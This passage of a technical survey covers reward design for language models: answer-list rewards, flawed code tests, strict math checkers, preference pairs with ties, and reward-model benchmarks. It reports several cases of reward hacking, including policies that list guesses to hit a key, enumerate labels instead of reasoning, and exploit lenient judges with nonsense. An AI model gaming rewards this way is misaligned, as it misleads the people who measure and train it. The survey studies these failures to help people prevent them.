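The penalty for each further answer also shrinks. A list with one correct answer gets a reward of 0.80 if it has three answers and 0.67 if it has ten, and the reward never falls below 0.60, however long the list is. Once a policy has listed ten answers, adding an eleventh raises the expected reward if that answer has slightly more than a 1% chance of being the stored one. A²Search's prompt sets a maximum of three answers, but the format checks that Zhang, Niu and colleagues describe don't enforce this limit.

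Oddly, the formula is much stricter about adding a genuine second answer than about adding a guess that might rescue a wrong response. Suppose "Tbilisi" is certain to be in the key and "Atlanta" might be. Leaving Atlanta out lowers the reward by 0.133 if the key includes it, and adding it lowers the reward by 0.133 if the key doesn't. Adding it therefore raises the expected reward only if the probability that it is in the key is above 50%. A guess that might rescue a wrong response needs only a 10% chance of doing so, because a rescue raises the reward from 0.1 to 0.867. So the reward gives the policy more reason to list answers when it is unsure than when the question has several right answers.

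Zhang, Niu and colleagues tried different sizes of penalty. With 0.2, the policy quickly learned to list many answers so that at least one would match. With 0.8, it gave close to one answer throughout training. They chose 0.4 because it kept the number of answers moderate. In the example above, a second guess would become worthwhile at about a 5% chance of being right with a penalty of 0.2, and about 25% with 0.8.

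The final 7B model gave 1.51 answers per question on average, and a single answer to about 75% of questions. It is unclear from these figures whether the extra answers were valid alternatives or guesses. One rough check is to compare how often the model gave several answers with how often the researchers' verification process found a valid alternative on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions with a verified alternative (%) | Questions given more than one answer (%) | Average number of answers |
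|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7 | 47.1 | 2.26 |
| PopQA | 14.7 | 25.0 | 1.42 |
| Natural Questions | 12.7 | 25.8 | 1.50 |
| HotpotQA | 11.1 | 27.8 | 1.53 |
| 2Wiki | 8.6 | 21.2 | 1.33 |
| Bamboogle | 8.0 | 13.6 | 1.31 |
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 15.4 | 1.31 |

On every benchmark, the model gave several answers much more often than the process found alternatives. The model was probably hedging in some cases, but the process also misses valid answers. Annotators recorded an average of 2.1 answers per question for AmbigQA, which is built from Natural Questions, and the model gave only 1.45 there.

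The MuSiQue figures are harder to explain unless the model was guessing. It gave more than three answers to 6.9% of the questions, and those responses must have contained about 11 answers each for the overall average to reach 2.26. Few questions have 11 valid answers, and the formula penalizes the last several very little. The model also scored lowest on MuSiQue, with an F1 of 30.1.

### Judges that reject conflicting answers

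A judge can block answer-listing by reading the whole response instead of searching it for a match. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a study of training for models that work with images, uses a judge that accepts equivalent answers but rejects false extra claims, contradictions and incomplete responses. A check before the judge also compares the complete response with the key, so a policy can't hide a wrong claim next to a right answer.

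A response to the Georgia question that gives both capitals contains no false claim, so this judge should accept it even if the key lists only Tbilisi. But the judge then needs another way to determine that Atlanta is correct.

xVerify, a small model trained to check answers, follows a simpler instruction. When an output contains several answers, it compares the final one with the key. This is sensible for a model that corrects itself halfway through a calculation. For a list, though, it could make the verdict depend on the order, so that "Atlanta or Tbilisi" passes and "Tbilisi or Atlanta" fails.

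Models can also list answers instead of doing the reasoning a task is meant to test. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule predicted. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes listed the labels case by case without finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Unlike a list of guesses, these lists could be entirely correct, so a penalty for wrong extra answers wouldn't have prevented them.

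### Working code that fails hidden tests

A code test written around one solution can reject other correct solutions, even though tests are meant to accept any program that does the right thing.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests taken from the original repair. OpenAI created it in 2024 partly because overly specific tests in an earlier version could reject correct solutions. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty tests remained.

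OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they demanded particular details of implementation and rejected many working solutions.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning that they checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned.
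- 5.1% had other faults.

Narrow tests work like an answer key that lists only one right answer. In one problem, the task was to make a tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared in the original repair but not in the problem description. A program could do everything the description asked and still fail because it used a different name for the function.

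Wide tests require a response to meet every requirement they check, including some that the model was never given. In one case, the original fix corrected three faults in a mathematical function, but the problem description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher if other problems have flaws too. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of these flaws and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not. A model that remembers such details can pass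 tests that reject an equally good solution.

The audit concerns a benchmark, but a training reward based on such tests would have the same faults. Adding tests doesn't necessarily help. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a language model wrote tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Weak tests have the opposite problem and accept wrong programs. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on the same 250 tasks, with rewards based on either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. An audit confirmed that 47.57% of these were wrong, so failing the larger set did not prove that a program was wrong. The weak tests inflated the training reward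 by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them finished only 0.20 points behind on new tasks. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and longer training might let them exploit the gaps in the tests.

### Correct mathematics that checkers reject

Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare answers by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. Rejections were more common on harder datasets and for stronger models, whose answers took more varied forms.

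Most of these errors concern how the answer is written. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers. One was the decimal 0.028672, which the checker rejected because the key held a fraction. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically identical rewrites, depending on which of four configurations was used.

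Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of about 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected were correct. This is a share of rejected answers only, so it isn't comparable with the 14% above. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

During training, about 20% of the policy's responses at each step were correct answers that the checker rejected. Early in training, the checker rejected every response for 50% of the prompts, although the policy had failed every attempt on only 35%. For the other 15%, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but every response scored 0, so GRPO had no training signal from those prompts.

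Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model to recheck the rejected answers. This raised the trained policy's average score from 51.82 to 54.46 and added about 6% overhead to training. Nearly all the gain came from a benchmark of answers chosen because they are hard to check, where the score rose from 58.64 to 68.68. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. A second base model gained 2.8 points on average, with the gains spread more widely across the benchmarks.

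Huang and colleagues got a similar benefit. Training with a rule-based checker gave an average score of 55.1, and adding a language model to recheck the answers the checker rejected raised this to 58.3. When GPT-4o, rather than a rule-based program, marked the final answers, the scores were 58.4 and 60.4, so the gap shrank from about 3 points to 2.

The added judge brings back the risk of exploitation. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one judge to recognise more correct answers, but after about 450 training steps the policy began earning reward for a lone "{" or long strings of nonsense. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which trick a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy already produced each trick by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred.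 Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted response is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

Lyu and colleagues didn't test answer-listing, but their method would be easy to apply to it. If a policy lists guesses in 5% of its responses and the judge wrongly accepts 60% of those lists, a training step with 256 responses rewards about eight of them. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy never learned a trick when a step rewarded fewer than about two responses that used it. Guessing also benefits a policy most on hard questions, so a developer who plans to use a lenient judge should measure both rates on hard questions before training.

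## Preference data in which both responses are acceptable

Unlike an answer key, preference pairs don't require anyone to list the correct answers in advance. But when raters must pick one response, the data don't show whether the other was also good. Suppose a rater sees a good haiku and a good limerick about rain and has to choose the better one. The rater would be happy with either, but if they pick the limerick, the dataset records it as "chosen" and the haiku as "rejected", exactly as it would if the haiku had been gibberish.

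Real datasets contain pairs like this. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) reproduce one from UltraFeedback, a common source of training pairs, in *TODO*. Both responses correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave each 8.5. They differ mainly in word order and format, but the dataset still labels one as preferred and the other as dispreferred.

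### One label or a hundred

Suppose 100 raters judge the two poems and split evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that gives both poems the same score incurs an average penalty of 0.69 per label. If it scores the limerick two points higher, the penalty is 0.13 on each of the 50 labels that favor the limerick and 2.13 on each of the other 50, for an average of 1.13. Equal scores therefore minimize the average penalty, which is the right result for an even split.

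If a pair has only one label and the rater chose the limerick, the penalty keeps falling as the limerick's lead grows, and only the other pairs in the dataset can limit the gap. If raters choose at random on similar pairs, the effects of their labels roughly cancel, but a small number of random labels often splits unevenly. Ten raters choosing at random have a 34% chance of splitting 7–3 or more unevenly, and a 7–3 split already produces a gap of 0.85, as in the Georgia example. Three raters always produce a majority, so a dataset that keeps only the majority vote records a winner every time.

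Random guesses also affect pairs in which one response really is better, because some raters won't notice the difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that these guesses shrink the learned reward gap. If equally good responses would tie half the time, their formula turns a true gap of 2 into a learned gap of 1.61, while a true gap of 0 stays at 0. Guessing therefore makes a reward model less confident that a good haiku beats prose, but it makes the model favour limericks only if the guesses lean towards them.

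### What decides a close pair

When a limerick and a haiku are about equally good, raters may prefer the limerick because it is longer or because they know the form better. If 55 of 100 raters choose the limerick for reasons like these, Bradley–Terry training fits a reward gap of log(55/45), or about 0.20. The gap is small, but it can affect every similar pair, and training the policy can magnify it.

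Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how much models rely on five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one cue while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. They used 100 pairs for each cue and collected three human judgements per pair.

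The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all the cues, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. The commercial judges chose the more flattering response about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

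These pairs weren't all ties. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. The correlation between a cue and a response being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. But if a cue can outweigh a difference that people notice, it can probably also decide between responses that seem equally good to them.

The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else differed between the responses, those rates would translate into reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. The responses with lists may also have had better content, but training a reward model on these labels doesn't easily separate the effect of content from that of format.

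More labels of the same kind don't solve this. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Training fits the differences between these scores to the labels, as Bradley–Terry training does.

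Moya and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that training generally gives weight to irrelevant cues such as length. This can happen because the chosen responses have more of the cue on average, or because the cue varies with quality and receives some of the weight due to quality. Their formula implies that the weight on length is zero only if the chosen responses are longer by exactly as much as their quality predicts. More data from the same source makes the estimate of this weight more precise but does not remove the weight.

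### Raters who disagree

Raters may split evenly because they are indifferent, or because half strongly prefer the haiku and half the limerick. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied such disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, using individual raters' judgements from two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and could call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. Leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters disagreed about the better response on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

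The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |
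| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Complying or refusing | 5 | 4 |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4 | 4 |

Most of these disagreements come from different views of what a good response looks like rather than from carelessness. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one response described itself as a robust database, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, so more care would not make the raters agree. Categorising the disagreements requires judgement, though, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6).

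Reward models scored pairs that divided raters much like pairs on which raters agreed. In a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings, the two responses' scores differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were sharply divided, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, gave the response it scored higher an 84% chance of winning on MultiPref's clear pairs and 76% on its ties. A language model acting as judge recognised ties better, picking a winner in 42.6% of them, but it picked one in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of clear ones.

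Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model that predicts a mean and a spread for each response. If some raters love limericks and others can't stand them, a limerick should get a wide spread. On MultiPref, this model picked the raters' preferred response about as accurately as a Bradley–Terry model did (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at identifying pairs that divided raters. Given one pair on which raters sharply disagreed and one on which they agreed, it ranked the first as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley–Terry model and 50% for guessing. A developer who used it to filter training data would still make many mistakes.

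Those experiments used models from 2024, but plain Bradley–Terry training still has trouble with ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated video, reports that it often produces sizeable score gaps between tied videos. Switching to a formula that gives ties their own probability brought those gaps close to zero.

### Formulas with room for a tie

Rao and Kupper published such a formula in 1967, and Davidson published another in 1970. Here, λ_A = exp(r_A) and λ_B = exp(r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores.

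Rao and Kupper:

- P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)
- P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

Davidson:

- P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))
- P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

The constant ν controls how common ties are. Both formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, which means ν = 1 for Rao and Kupper and ν = 0 for Davidson. (Some papers, including *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010), write Davidson's formula without the 2, so their values of ν are twice as large.)

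*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two options is below the threshold the judge can perceive. Davidson wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to stay at the ratio of their strengths, λ_A/λ_B, however often people declare ties.

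Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With those settings, the two formulas give the following predictions for a good haiku that scores 2 against prose that scores 0.

| Formula | Haiku wins (%) | Tie (%) | Prose wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 88.1 | 0 | 11.9 |
| Rao–Kupper | 71.1 | 24.6 | 4.3 |
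| Davidson | 53.4 | 39.3 | 7.2 |

The choice of formula affects the reward gap a developer learns by ignoring ties and fitting Bradley–Terry. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2 and the developer has unlimited labels. If raters follow Davidson's formula, dropping the ties gives a learned gap of exactly 2, because the remaining labels have the right odds. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, dropping the ties gives 2.80. Making raters guess instead of declaring ties shrinks the gap to 1.00 under Davidson and 1.61 under Rao–Kupper. Dropping ties can therefore be harmless or exaggerate differences, depending on why raters declare them.

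Modelling ties also changes how training adjusts the scores of tied responses. If the two scores are equal, ordinary DPO still raises the score of the response labelled "chosen" and lowers the other. With a tie formula, training leaves equal scores unchanged and moves unequal scores closer together, whichever response scores higher.

A "tie" label doesn't distinguish two good poems from two bad ones. In both cases, the training target is a reward gap of zero.

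### Dropping, keeping or modelling ties

Developers have often dropped pairs of similar responses from preference data. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded such pairs, and Qwen2, whose developers paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

To test this practice, they trained models to translate and summarise. For each sentence in the translation experiments, a model wrote 32 translations. The ones with the highest and lowest automatic quality scores formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened performance, and the best DPO models all used only clear pairs. When the tied pairs were added with either tie formula, the models performed about as well as the best ones trained on clear pairs and moved less far from the reference model.

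But the models trained only on clear pairs handled new tied pairs badly. One had an average score gap of 0.7, close to zero, but a standard deviation of 13.2. It strongly favoured one translation in almost every pair, and these errors cancelled out in the average. The corresponding Rao–Kupper model had an average gap of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. A developer who only checks how well the model translates would miss this difference.

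Guo and colleagues tested a version of the Rao–Kupper formula on general conversation. They trained Mistral-7B on 20,000 pairs and varied the share of ties, counting two responses as tied when GPT-4 gave them the same score. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

| Share of ties in training (%) | Ordinary DPO | With tie formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.46 | 6.74 |
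| 10 | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20 | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30 | 6.14 | 6.24 |

The tie formula did better in every row, but its advantage was nearly three times as large with no ties as with 30%. Ties can't explain the advantage in the top row, but the formula also requires a wider gap on clear pairs, which probably helped. The total number of pairs was fixed, so each tie replaced a clear pair, which may be why both columns fall as the share of ties rises. With Llama 3 8B, the formula worked best with 20% ties. On a set of human-labelled conversations, adding 17% ties raised the tie formula's accuracy on held-out pairs from 76.8% to 78.5% and lowered ordinary DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%.

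A simpler method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and counts a tie as half a win for each response. The penalty is lowest when the two scores are equal, and there is no ν to set. *RENEW* (2026) compared this with dropping ties when training models to predict what happens next in small puzzle games. The differences were small and inconsistent, and most were within the margin of error. Many of the ties were probably uninformative because both predictions had exactly the same error.

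### Ties chosen to cancel a bias

Ties are much more useful when the two responses differ a lot in irrelevant cues. Moya and colleagues deliberately added such pairs, equal in quality, and picked the "winner" of each at random. Because a response with more of a given cue wins only half the time, the model learns to give that cue less weight. Under their simplifying assumptions, if a quarter of the training pairs are ties and the cues vary five times as much in the ties as in the other pairs, the weight on those cues falls to at most 37.5% of what it was.

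One experiment used invented hotels to compare DPO trained with and without ties. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the age of the building only correlated with the answer. On new pairs like the training data, DPO was right 92.3% of the time without the ties and 92.4% with them. When the researchers reversed the correlations, its accuracy was 64.2% without the ties and 86.7% with them.

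Chen and colleagues found that extra ties hurt ordinary DPO, which seems to contradict this result, but their tied pairs weren't designed to cancel misleading cues. They always labelled the translation with the slightly higher automatic score as preferred, and they measured performance with the same kind of score. Moya and colleagues balanced the labels, and the ties helped when the misleading cues no longer predicted the better response. A developer who tests only on data like the training data could easily miss this benefit.

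A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), chooses which ties to include by ranking candidates by how far apart the current model scores the two responses. Training on a tie between a haiku and a limerick changes nothing if the model already scores them equally, but it can correct a model that puts the limerick five points ahead. On the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy with the correlations reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. On a task where the misleading cue was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The model had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers controlled the cues in both tasks.

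*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels its ties in one direction instead of at random, to cancel a known bias in the other pairs. This can remove more of the bias than random labelling does, but a wrong estimate of the size of the bias would introduce a new one.

All of these methods depend on knowing that two responses are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original method, described raters who can judge only whether a response looks good after a careful check. Ties based on that check can stop a model from relying on what looks good at a glance, but they can't correct what the check misses. Whether the poem's form matters also depends on the prompt. A haiku and a limerick tie if the user asked for "a haiku or a limerick", but only the haiku is right if the user asked for a haiku.

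### Near-copies split the vote

Some developers show each rater three or more responses instead of two and ask for the best one. This causes problems if several of the responses are nearly the same.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of guessing a person's favourite pet. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" get equal scores. The usual formula gives each answer a share proportional to exp(score), so if "feline" is added with the same score, each answer gets a third. But adding "feline" doesn't change how many people prefer dogs, so the realistic shares are a half for "dog" and a quarter each for "cat" and "feline".

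The formula assumes that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, the "IIA" of the paper's title. Near-copies of an option violate this assumption, and training can then produce a model with the opposite preferences.

Xu and colleagues consider a case in which 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. Suppose the kinds are limericks and haikus, and each rater sees two equally good limericks and one haiku. The limerick fans split their votes, so each limerick gets 30% and the haiku gets 40%. A reward model that matches these shares scores the haiku higher by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, although most people prefer limericks. If raters see only one limerick and the haiku, the limerick correctly scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

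The same thing can happen when people like both forms equally. If there are three haikus and one limerick, and raters are evenly divided between the forms, each haiku gets a sixth of the votes and the limerick gets half. The limerick leads each haiku by log 3, or 1.10, only because the haikus split their votes three ways.

The researchers reproduced the reversal with a real reward model, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training example had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each example had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance because it had learned to favour GPT-3.5's answers. The researchers report results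 for only one prompt, but the arithmetic behind the reversal doesn't depend on the prompt's wording.

Standard reward models and DPO avoid this failure as long as they learn from pairs. Some other methods don't, because they use the probability of writing a response as its score. Xu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people prefer an answer that can be worded in 10 ways over one that can be worded in 100 ways. One such method, trained on plenty of pairs, would give the preferred answer only 13% of the time.

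Developers who want to show four responses at once can ask for a full ranking and split it into pairs. In the example with three haikus, half the raters would rank the limerick above all three haikus and half would rank it below them, so the limerick would be preferred in half of its comparisons with each haiku. Removing near-copies before raters see them also helps.

### What to collect

A "both good" button is the most direct way to record that the haiku and the limerick are both good. It should be separate from "both bad", since the tie formulas don't distinguish between the two. Raters won't agree on every close pair, though. MultiPref's raters could choose a tie, and they still disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs.

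Rating each response separately also distinguishes two good poems, such as a haiku and a limerick that both get 5 out of 5, from two bad ones that both get 2. But a short scale can hide real differences. *IRPM* (2026) found that a model trained to score responses separately gave both the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. It treats this as a weakness and breaks most of the ties by averaging eight scores. Breaking ties makes sense on a benchmark where one response is always better, but for the rain prompt it could replace a correct tie with noise.

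Researchers can tell indifference from disagreement if several people judge each pair and the dataset keeps every label. If four raters comparing a limerick with another poem all say "both good", either poem will do. If two strongly prefer the limerick and two strongly prefer the other poem, a policy that always writes limericks will disappoint many users. Four judgements cost four times as much as one, so it makes sense to collect them for pairs that the first rater found close. Even then, four raters who choose between two responses at random will all agree one time in eight.

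A dataset can also compare acceptable responses only with unacceptable ones, not with each other. Suppose a prompt asks for a poem about rain, and a haiku and a limerick are each preferred to a prose response 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry training scores both poems log 9, or about 2.20, above the prose, so they get equal scores without being compared directly. However, the rejected responses need to be equally bad. If the haiku is preferred to nonsense 95% of the time, the limerick is preferred to a near miss 75% of the time, and the reward model gives the nonsense and the near miss the same score, the haiku scores 1.85 higher than the limerick only because its opponent was worse.

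The way developers choose these pairs can also reintroduce a bias. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) notes that a single reference answer is "rarely the unique optimum" in open-ended writing, and describes building writing pairs from responses scored by the developers' own reward model. If such a reward model slightly favours limericks, more limericks will be labelled as preferred and more haikus as rejected. Pairing good haikus with bad haikus, and good limericks with bad limericks, avoids this because both responses in each pair then have the same form.

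## Testing whether reward models score equally good answers equally

Whatever in the training data caused it, an arbitrary preference between acceptable answers is easy to look for once a reward model exists. A developer takes a prompt whose acceptable set is known, scores several acceptable and unacceptable answers, and checks for two properties:

- Every acceptable answer scores higher than every unacceptable one.
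- The spread among the acceptable answers, from highest to lowest, is smaller than the gap between the lowest acceptable answer and the highest unacceptable one.

A reward model can have the first property without the second. Here are invented scores from two reward models for the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow".

| Answer | Uneven reward model | Even reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 3.4 |
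| Blue | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Green | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Yellow | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Orange | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Violet | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Indigo | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both reward models score all seven colours above brown. The uneven one has a spread of 4.0 and a gap of only 0.5, while the even one has a spread of 0.4 and a gap of 2.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the uneven model's scores imply a 98% probability that a rater would prefer red to indigo, but only a 62% probability that a rater would prefer indigo to brown.

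Uneven scores can cause training to discourage correct answers. Suppose the policy gives two correct responses, "red" and "indigo", and one wrong response, "brown". The uneven reward model's average score is 2.17, with "indigo" 1.17 below it and "brown" 1.67 below it, so GRPO would discourage both. With the even reward model, the average is 2.3, and both correct answers score above it.

The second property compares two differences within one reward model because a spread of 4.0 could be large for one model and small for another.

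### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues test both properties in a part of RewardBench 2 called Ties. Ties has 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, including the rainbow question. They wrote these prompts with help from AI models, whereas about 70% of the whole benchmark comes from real conversations with chatbots. They produced the answers by varying the instructions given to a model, then checked them by hand.

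In the benchmark's other five parts, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, and a reward model passes if it scores the good one highest. Ties prompts have many good and many bad answers, with 20 or more answers for some prompts, according to the instructions for the benchmark's code, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Comparing them all at once would be impractical, so a judge has to rate each answer separately.

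Let H be the highest score of any correct answer, L the lowest score of any correct answer, and U the highest score of any incorrect answer. The two checks are then:

- accuracy: L > U
- margin: L − U > H − L

The Ties score is a weighted combination of accuracy and margin, though the paper does not give the weights. If accuracy had weight w and margin 1 − w, the uneven reward model would score w on the rainbow prompt and the even one would score 1.

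Rearranging the margin check gives L > (H + U)/2, so the lowest-scoring correct answer must score above the midpoint between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. For the uneven reward model, that midpoint is 2.75, and orange, violet and indigo all score below it.

One low score for a correct answer is enough to fail, so prompts with more correct answers are harder. Suppose a reward model adds normally distributed random error, with a standard deviation of 1, to each correct answer's score. The expected difference between the highest and lowest scores is about 1.1 with two correct answers, 2.7 with seven and 3.7 with twenty. The model therefore needs a much wider gap to pass on prompts with more correct answers.

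### Results from 2025 models

The benchmark's final score is the unweighted average of the scores on its six parts, so the 102 Ties prompts make up about 5% of the benchmark but count for a sixth of the score. The table gives some results from the version of the paper published in 2026.

| Model | Kind | Ties | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | Judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
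| LMUnit, based on Qwen2.5 72B | Judge | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| PGRM | Reward model | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Malik and colleagues' 70B model | Reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

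The reward model with the highest average score was well behind the leaders on Ties. Small differences mean little, because each prompt counts for about one point and the gap between 90.6 and 88.3 is two or three prompts. The models are also old, so the results are a poor guide to the judges developers use today.

Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, but not always its Ties category. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) lists Ties among the six categories it evaluates. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting, and reports results only on the other five. An average over those five could hide unevenness like that of the reward model described above.

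*Reflective Context Learning* (2026), which studies how to improve a model's instructions, puts the second property into a judge's starting instructions. The judge should keep the scores of correct answers close together and save larger gaps for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. It is easy to give a judge this instruction, but a conventional reward model has to learn the property from its training data.

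Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, separately and together. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has about 80,000 selected from existing datasets. The table gives Ties scores for the best reward model of each type.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised training only | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
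| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 49.1 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 51.2 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Using both collections helped every time. One possible reason is that the collections have different arbitrary preferences, which partly cancel, but the experiment didn't test this. It is also unclear whether the data explain all of Qwen's jump to 87.6, because the Ties score is sensitive to training settings too. With the Tulu data alone, a second pass through the training set raised Qwen's score from 47.5 to 62.4, and a third lowered it to 58.5.

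Size also helped. With both collections, the 70B version of Llama scored 88.3, compared with 76.4 for the 8B version.

### Judges that give the same rating

Malik and colleagues had judges rate responses from 1 to 10 and found that the judges often gave several responses to a prompt the same rating. On the five ordinary parts of the benchmark, these ties lower a judge's score. A judge scores 0.5 if it gives its top rating to the good response and one bad response, and 0.25 if it gives all four responses the same rating.

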